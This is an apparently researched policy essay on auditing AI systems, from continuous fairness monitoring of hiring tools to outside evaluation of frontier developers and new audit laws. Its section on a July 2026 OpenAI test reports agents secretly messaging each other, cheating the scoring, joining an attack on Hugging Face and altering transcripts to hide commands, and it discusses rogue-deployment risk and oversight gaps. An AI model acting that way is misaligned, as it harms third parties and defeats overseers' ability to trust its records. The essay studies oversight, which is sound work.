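An employer would probably want to watch several groups or offices at once. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, studied how to combine the results. The standard method runs a separate bet for each group and multiplies the alarm level by the number of groups. With ten offices, the alarm level rises from 20 to 200, and finding the gap of 60% to 50% takes about 530 pairs from the affected office. If all ten offices have the problem, multiplying their wealths together is much faster and would raise the alarm after about 30 pairs from each. But if only one office has it, losses on the other nine can outweigh the evidence from that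 office. Bharti and colleagues therefore built a test that balances the two approaches.

Chugg and colleagues tried their test on credit default, US census and insurance data, and it still worked when they retrained the model partway through. Because these were existing datasets, the experiments show that the mathematics works but not that an employer would act on an alarm.

### Which changes can a company make without a new review?

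Monitoring can find a problem after a change, but regulators also have to decide which changes need approval first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

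The maker of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it on recent patients every six months, and to release each new version only if it catches at least 80% of cases in a test. The maker couldn't use this plan to turn the model into a test for pneumonia, because the changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in that assessment don't count.

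The two rules look similar but differ in who checks the plan. An FDA reviewer reads the American plan before the device goes on sale. Under the EU Act, the vendor of a hiring tool assesses itself, so it would in effect approve its own plan. A vendor could describe its future changes so broadly that almost none of them would need a new assessment.

The EU rule also covers only changes to the system. The recruiters' shorter list and the fashion for two-column CVs would not count, because the vendor changed nothing. The Act deals with such cases through monitoring, which requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as their systems are in use. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning about them. Organisations that use the systems have to monitor them too. ETSI presents its cycle as one way to meet the monitoring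 duty but acknowledges that the Act doesn't require the cycle. The Act's requirements for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, so no one will know for some time how well vendors monitor their tools.

### The first judgement still happens on one day

Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, disagrees with people who conclude that continuous auditing will replace ordinary audits. In April 2026 Australia's financial regulator, APRA, criticised banks and insurers for relying on point-in-time methods for models that change. In *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (2026), Brown accepts the criticism but points out that monitoring software is itself a system that someone has to check. Before the cycle can start, a person has to judge, from the evidence available at that point, whether 0.8 is the right threshold, whether the logs are complete, and whether the ratio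 captures what the law requires.

Brown finds support for this in the ETSI standard itself, which requires the people who will rely on the results to approve the metrics and methods before the cycle begins. He compares software that nobody independent has checked to a confident report writer with no grounds for its reports. Adding a second AI system to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check the second. Vadlamani and colleagues raise the same problem about using an AI model as the auditor.

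Brown's firm sells the one-off reviews he recommends, but his argument is sound. Continuous auditing is still useful, because the ratio changes more often than the rules for measuring it. It is reasonable to check the rules once a year and the ratio every month. APRA also found that many internal auditors lacked the skills to examine AI. Brown adds that a company without the skills for a single evaluation probably can't design a monitoring system either.

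The ETSI standard is weaker on this point than Brown suggests. He expects the first review to be repeated at regular intervals as well as after material changes, but the standard requires a new approval only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. It would therefore not require one if recruiters found a way to keep the ratio above 0.8 without treating women any better. Where an outside auditor takes part, the standard lets her "verify or formally accept" the company's choice of metrics, and an auditor who only accepts them may do little more than sign a form.

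### What the software doesn't measure

A dashboard can become an automated checklist that records whether a step was done but not whether it worked. Suppose the employer's dashboard shows green for human review when recruiters open at least 90% of the CVs the tool has marked for rejection. In March they opened 94%, so the dashboard would have been green. It would have stayed green every week even though recruiters corrected only a fifth of the tool's wrong rejections.

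Two of ETSI's rules make this more likely. A requirement is supposed to enter the cycle only if it can be turned into a metric and audited continuously, which favours things that are easy to measure. It is hard to measure whether recruiters feel free to overrule the tool, so that requirement could easily be left out. The standard also excludes from the assessment any risk that a company decides to accept instead of reducing, so a vendor could accept the risk that its tool penalises career breaks and still have the status "compliant".

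Auditors can counter this by testing the safeguards directly, as with the invented applicants who deserve to be reinstated. Srivastava would also test the monitoring itself, for instance by forcing a failure or cutting off its data to see whether anyone notices. These tests cost much more than reading a dashboard, so an employer might do them twice a year.

Some results arrive too late for any audit schedule to help. Suppose the employer wants to know whether the scores predict job performance equally well for men and women. It hires ten men and ten women a month and reviews them after a year. If the test needed 300 pairs, as in the earlier example, the alarm would take about three and a half years, with 12 months until the first reviews and another 30 to collect enough of them. The vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. A panel that rereads a sample of CVs every few months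 would be quicker, but it would measure the panel's opinion of the applicants rather than how well they do the job.

Unknown failures are even harder to detect. OpenAI's evaluations missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them measured it, and running them every hour would have missed it too. ETSI's list of evidence includes incident reports, which could help because users can complain about things that no one thought to measure, although rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

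Even known dangers may have no agreed measure to monitor. Vadlamani and colleagues note that fairness has some written specifications, such as the four-fifths rule, while much work on AI safety still assumes that people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it. Software can't check such a judgement against a threshold, so continuous auditing is likely to work best for hiring, credit and similar decisions, where the system makes many comparable choices and the criterion is a rate.

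### Can a constant auditor stay independent?

Under ETSI's standard, the audited company chooses the scope, writes the metrics, runs the software and supplies the evidence. In self-assessment, it also issues the result. An outside certifier who reads the vendor's data feed every hour still sees only what the vendor sends. If six false answers out of 400 can turn a fail into a pass, the vendor would need to alter only a little of the data. The certifier could reduce this risk by taking some logs directly from the employer and comparing them with the vendor's.

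Continuous auditing also changes the auditor's relationship with the vendor. An auditor who speaks to the vendor's engineers every week will understand the tool better than one who visits once a year, but she may also get used to their explanations. If she helps choose a metric or suggests how to fix an alarm, she may later have to judge whether her own advice worked. ETSI's standard requires her to stay independent and objective, but it also expects her to give feedback on how the company runs the process.

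It isn't clear how often this happens in AI auditing, but the remedies used in ordinary audits would probably help. One firm could design the metrics and another judge the results, or the auditor could report alarms without advising on repairs. For their multi-year audits of frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues want more than one auditor and a source of payment other than the company. These rules seem more important for continuous audits than yearly ones, because a firm that has connected its software to a client's systems has more to lose if the client leaves.

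### Does continuous auditing reduce harm?

There is very little evidence on whether continuous auditing leads to fewer harmful decisions than yearly audits. ETSI's examples are invented, and Srivastava's method is untested. The Gujarat experiment is probably the closest real evidence, since plants polluted less when engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. But the experiment also changed who chose and paid the auditors, and it tested three visits a year rather than constant monitoring.

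Researchers could run a similar experiment with hiring tools. A vendor with several hundred customers could randomly assign half of them to monthly alarms and the other half to a yearly audit. After two years, the researchers could compare how long each group took to correct a low ratio, how many false alarms the first group had to investigate, and whether its recruiters had started to ignore the alarms.

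## How are the leading AI developers audited today?

The main concerns about the leading AI developers are harder to count than a hiring tool's decisions. A model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, someone might steal its weights, or AI agents working inside the company might take unauthorised actions. An audit's value therefore depends largely on what the auditor is allowed to see and how much she has to take the company's word.

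Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, didn't exist yet. Companies took part in outside evaluations voluntarily, under confidential contracts. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer and looked at a model once, even if the company later changed it. Some companies mentioned outside evaluators in their reports without naming them.

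Outsiders have since gained much more access. In 2026, at the companies' invitation, one non-profit, METR, assessed four developers, investigated a serious incident on OpenAI's premises and began working inside Anthropic.

### What each assurance level would establish

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in access, scope, trust in the company's statements and duration:

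| Level | Access | Scope | Trust in the company's statements | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, a little non-public information | One system and the decisions about it | Auditors take most statements at face value | A few weeks to a few months |
| 2 (moderate) | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, decision records, interviews | One or more systems, plus the company's wider practices | Auditors rely mainly on direct evidence, but assume that nobody is deceiving them | Months at least |
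| 3 (high) | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety | Everything the company does | Auditors check every important claim, but assume that their monitoring works | Several years |
| 4 (very high) | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Everything, including attempts to hide activity | Auditors assume that the company may be trying to cheat | Continuous |

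Suppose a developer says that its public model can't help with new kinds of cyberattack, and a level 1 auditor reports that she found no evidence of this ability in three weeks of testing. Her report would be very weak evidence about a stronger model that the company's engineers use internally, because she never examined it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake readers make when they take an auditor's correct conclusion about one product as a verdict on the whole company.

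At level 2, the auditor would rerun some of the developer's tests, check that managers had followed their release rules, and compare statistical signatures of the tested model and the deployed one. She would probably catch careless work or cherry-picked results, but she could still miss a model that the company had deliberately hidden from her.

Auditors at the higher levels would look for hidden models through compute accounting, which means tracking how a company used its computing power. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 72 million chip-hours. If its records of training, research and customer use add up to 65 million, the auditor has to ask about the other 7 million. The chips may have been idle, the records may be poor, or the developer may not have disclosed a training run. A level 3 auditor should catch most large undisclosed runs this way. A level 4 auditor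 would also check the chips and records for tampering, because a company that hides a training run could also falsify its accounts. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

The paper calls level 1 the peak of current practice and recommends it as the minimum for all frontier AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its summary rules out levels 3 and 4 for now, but the body of the paper describes level 3 only as at least very difficult. With enough investment, the paper estimates, auditors might be ready for level 3 by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027. Its cost estimates, which it treats as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4.

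Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a level 1 engagement, the minimum, wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards. They include it because it still provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

The levels also assume that access, scope and time increase together, but in real engagements an evaluator may get unusually deep access for less than a week.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

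Most outside testing of frontier models has centred on releases. A developer finishes a model, lets evaluators test it, and publishes some of their results at launch. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to instead assess each company periodically for the risk of losing control of its AI, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry.

METR published the first such assessment, its Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models internally. They examined what the models could do, whether they behaved as intended, and how well the companies monitored them.

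METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on its own without people knowing. This conclusion is about what could have happened and doesn't mean that METR found a rogue deployment.

An audit timed to a release can easily come too late for this kind of risk. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, lets its engineers use it from February as an agent that can change the company's code, and sells it to the public from May. An evaluator who tests it in April would do so two months after the agent started work. If the developer decides not to sell the model, there will be no release to prompt a test. A periodic review of the company would include the model in both cases, if the company disclosed it.

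However, a company could finish and release a model between two reviews, so it makes sense to keep some checks before release as well. METR itself assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its launch in November 2025.

METR has also done narrower work, examining companies' own accounts of their risks. Brundage and colleagues count its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, its evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers try to mark where non-public evidence informed their conclusions. This helps readers tell which conclusions they can check and which they have to accept on trust.

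The accountants' distinction between attestation and direct engagements fits these two kinds of work fairly well. In the review, Anthropic made the argument and METR looked for weaknesses in it. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR made the assessment itself, so it could raise a danger that none of the four companies had written about. But METR still depended on those companies for the models and most of the facts about how they used them.

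### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of a large number of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had been given impossible tasks because of a flaw in the test, and they worked together on ways to cheat the scoring. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn more about how the test was scored.

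OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate at its offices. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Unlike in the audits described so far, the investigators were answering seven questions about what the agents did and why, not judging OpenAI against a requirement.

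The investigators spent six days on site. OpenAI had planned for two, at the end of July, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They did not learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If the investigation had ended on schedule, they would have published that mistake.

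OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry, including its dates, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators didn't cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation, or the repairs it planned. They could therefore explain much about how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, which may matter more to a company or regulator deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next test.

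The choice of dates also matters because an investigator whom a company hires to examine one incident is unlikely to find another that the company hasn't mentioned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about a separate, earlier incident, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki.

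METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy. It accepted free credits for OpenAI's computing services and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth, roughly what Brundage and colleagues think an entire level 1 audit would cost. Such credits are normally used to run OpenAI's own models, so some of the analysis probably relied on models from the company under investigation.

The investigators needed that help because OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Each of the three would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to finish them all in the six days. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. For example, the software that sorted the messages distinguished two kinds of cheating so poorly that the investigators combined them into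 one category.

Some of the records were unreliable too. The agents had worked out how to make the transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such alterations, and all the ones METR saw were small. The true share may be higher, because the figure includes only alterations that a person or program noticed. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data.

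As with the ranking tool, a second set of logs would help, especially if it came from a system the agents couldn't reach. Having a person or another company's model recheck a random sample of the AI's analysis would also have been worthwhile.

OpenAI and METR agreed at the outset that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. At the front of the public version, METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This is helpful, though readers have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

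METR also acknowledges that it relies on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in after the next incident. They say this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but that they stand by their conclusions. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR had no contract to win, but it still had a reason to consider OpenAI's reaction.

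The investigators found OpenAI forthcoming with answers and data, and think the exercise sets an excellent precedent. The public almost certainly learned far more from it than it would have from OpenAI's account alone, especially as METR didn't see that account before publication or check its claims. But the terms of the inquiry are a less attractive precedent, because OpenAI chose which days the investigators could examine.

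### Evaluators inside the company

METR had to be invited three times to finish one investigation. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan that would let outside evaluators stay instead of having to be invited back.

Amodei wrote a few days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Nolan reports that Amodei wanted to slow frontier AI development in three steps. First, every frontier developer would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards that limit how fast they advance. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

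Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, promising evaluators the same access as its own risk assessment teams and the right to publish findings without its editorial control. On 15 October it announced that a METR team had started to receive this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

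The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that an insider who isn't an employee can read it all and tell the public what it implies. Permanent access also lets an evaluator start adapting her tests while engineers are training a model, rather than a week before launch. The extra time is useful because, according to Krywko, frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

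Evelyn Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, raised what she called "inconvenient questions" about whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

Amodei compared his plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks the comparison fails. Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force a change of management and, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators can investigate and report, but they can't stop a company from training or releasing a model. Hill's comments appear in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a CNBC report.

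She adds that if the company picks the evaluators, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions, the result looks much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up on its own. The main answer to this is the evaluators' right to publish, because an ordinary compliance department can't tell the public that its employer is taking a serious risk. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and tests unreleased models, says that evaluators without a veto can at least document a risk the developer missed, so that the company has to make an informed decision.

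Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors carry out the audits, while public authorities set minimum standards for the auditors' independence and punish misleading audits. They argue that governments would struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that it is safer not to give one institution all the power over AI oversight. This would answer Hill's objection only if a government could also act on what an honest auditor found.

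Stronger powers don't remove the separate danger of capture. Hill acknowledges that bank supervisors failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics have often accused them afterwards of being too close to the banks. Like continuous auditors, evaluators who work inside a company for years may get used to its explanations. If they also need the company's permission to stay, they have the motive that METR described after its week at OpenAI throughout their time there.

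On 18 September more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter with conditions for such arrangements. Under AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a developer should not:

- own or govern the organisation that evaluates it, or have other significant business with it;
- make any payment depend on the findings;
- sue or otherwise retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions that they reached by reasonable methods.

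The signatories also want funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and direct contact between evaluators and the company's board. The condition on other business is easier for a non-profit to meet than for a consultancy as large as Accenture, whose ordinary work may well involve a developer's products. Some signatories work for organisations that do evaluations, such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce, so they stand to benefit if companies hire evaluators, though the conditions would also apply to them.

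The letter restricts redaction more than the terms of the OpenAI inquiry, which let OpenAI remove anything that wasn't already public. Under the letter, a company could remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and would have to finish within a time limit. Amodei's plan allows limited redactions. The letter's permitted reasons are still open to dispute, since a developer could describe almost any detail of how it trains a model as intellectual property. A neutral referee for disputed passages would help, as would a rule that the evaluator may always say that she disagreed with a redaction.

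The letter also asks each company to give several evaluation organisations access and let them say publicly where they disagree. METR currently does a large share of this work, so if its staff have a blind spot, it will probably affect their assessments of four companies.

Apollo Research welcomed the companies' commitments, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The paper proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. This resembles testing a safety case and would give evaluators a definite result to report. However, a developer could pass easily by making only cautious claims, so evaluators should be free to add claims of their own.

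Other critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI are using fears about safety to promote regulation that would protect them from competition and liability. Hill notes that constant supervision is expensive for banks and can favour those large enough to absorb the cost. Similarly, hosting six evaluators would be a minor expense for an AI developer with billions in revenue, but might be a significant one for a start-up.

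### What Illinois will require

Everything described so far depends on a company's consent, which it can withdraw. Illinois has made audits a legal duty through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits every year and publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage's institute, AVERI, endorsed the bill.

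The threshold makes the law easy to apply because companies already calculate their revenue, but revenue is an imperfect guide to danger. The law would exempt a new company with a very capable model and few customers while covering a larger company with a weaker model.

These are compliance audits, in which the auditor judges whether the developer met its obligations. How much an audit shows about safety depends on what those obligations are. If the developer has to follow a safety plan it wrote itself, the audit has the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Suppose the plan promises to test each model for dangerous hacking ability before release. The auditor checks that there are test results dated before the release and passes the company. If the developer's agents attacked another company during an internal test, as OpenAI's did, that might not breach the plan.

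Still, a compliance auditor has something definite to check. In the EU's platform audits, auditors often failed companies on specific duties but seldom on the vague duty to reduce systemic risk. An Illinois auditor might likewise struggle to decide whether a model was "safe", but she could more easily check a precise promise, for instance by asking to see every model that staff used internally and checking how many the company had tested.

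The published summaries may be the weaker part of the law. Unless somebody requires it, a company can leave out the auditor's time and access, as most of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored did. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models deals with a related problem. Developers that sign it must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time.)

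### What six companies promised the White House

In late September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

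The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a list. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

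These commitments don't specify when the auditors must finish. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, announce that it had met the deadline, and not receive the first report until 2028.

The order of the dates is also odd. An auditor needs criteria, but the only standards on the list are due a month after she is hired, so she may have nothing to judge the company against until the end of January. The company will write those standards itself, and if she helps, that would compromise her independence.

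The entry on auditors says only that each company will hire an external one. It doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the auditor may see, or whether anyone will publish the results. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with independent external auditors "or evaluators", which is broader. On that reading, Anthropic's arrangement with METR may already fulfil the pledge, and another signatory could fulfil it by hiring a consultancy to read its policies for two weeks.

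The existing and planned arrangements test quite different things:

| Arrangement | What obliges the company | Who is covered | Compliance or safety? | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Nothing, participation is voluntary | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Safety, mainly the risk from agents used internally | A public report |
| Inquiry at OpenAI | Nothing, OpenAI invited the investigators | One incident over 18 days | Neither as a whole, since it explained what the agents did | A public report with redactions |
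| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic's own commitment | Anthropic | Both, because they may examine models and practices | METR's published assessments |
| SB 315 | State law, from 2028 | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Compliance | Yearly summaries |
| White House accord | A voluntary pledge | Six companies | Undefined, but probably compliance with each company's own standards | No stated right to a report |

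Companies can end the arrangements that focus most directly on safety whenever they like, and the only arrangement with legal force covers compliance. A legislature could narrow this gap without asking auditors to certify that a model is safe. It could require every developer's plan to cover models used only inside the company, and give investigators the right to enter after a serious incident and to choose the dates and questions themselves.
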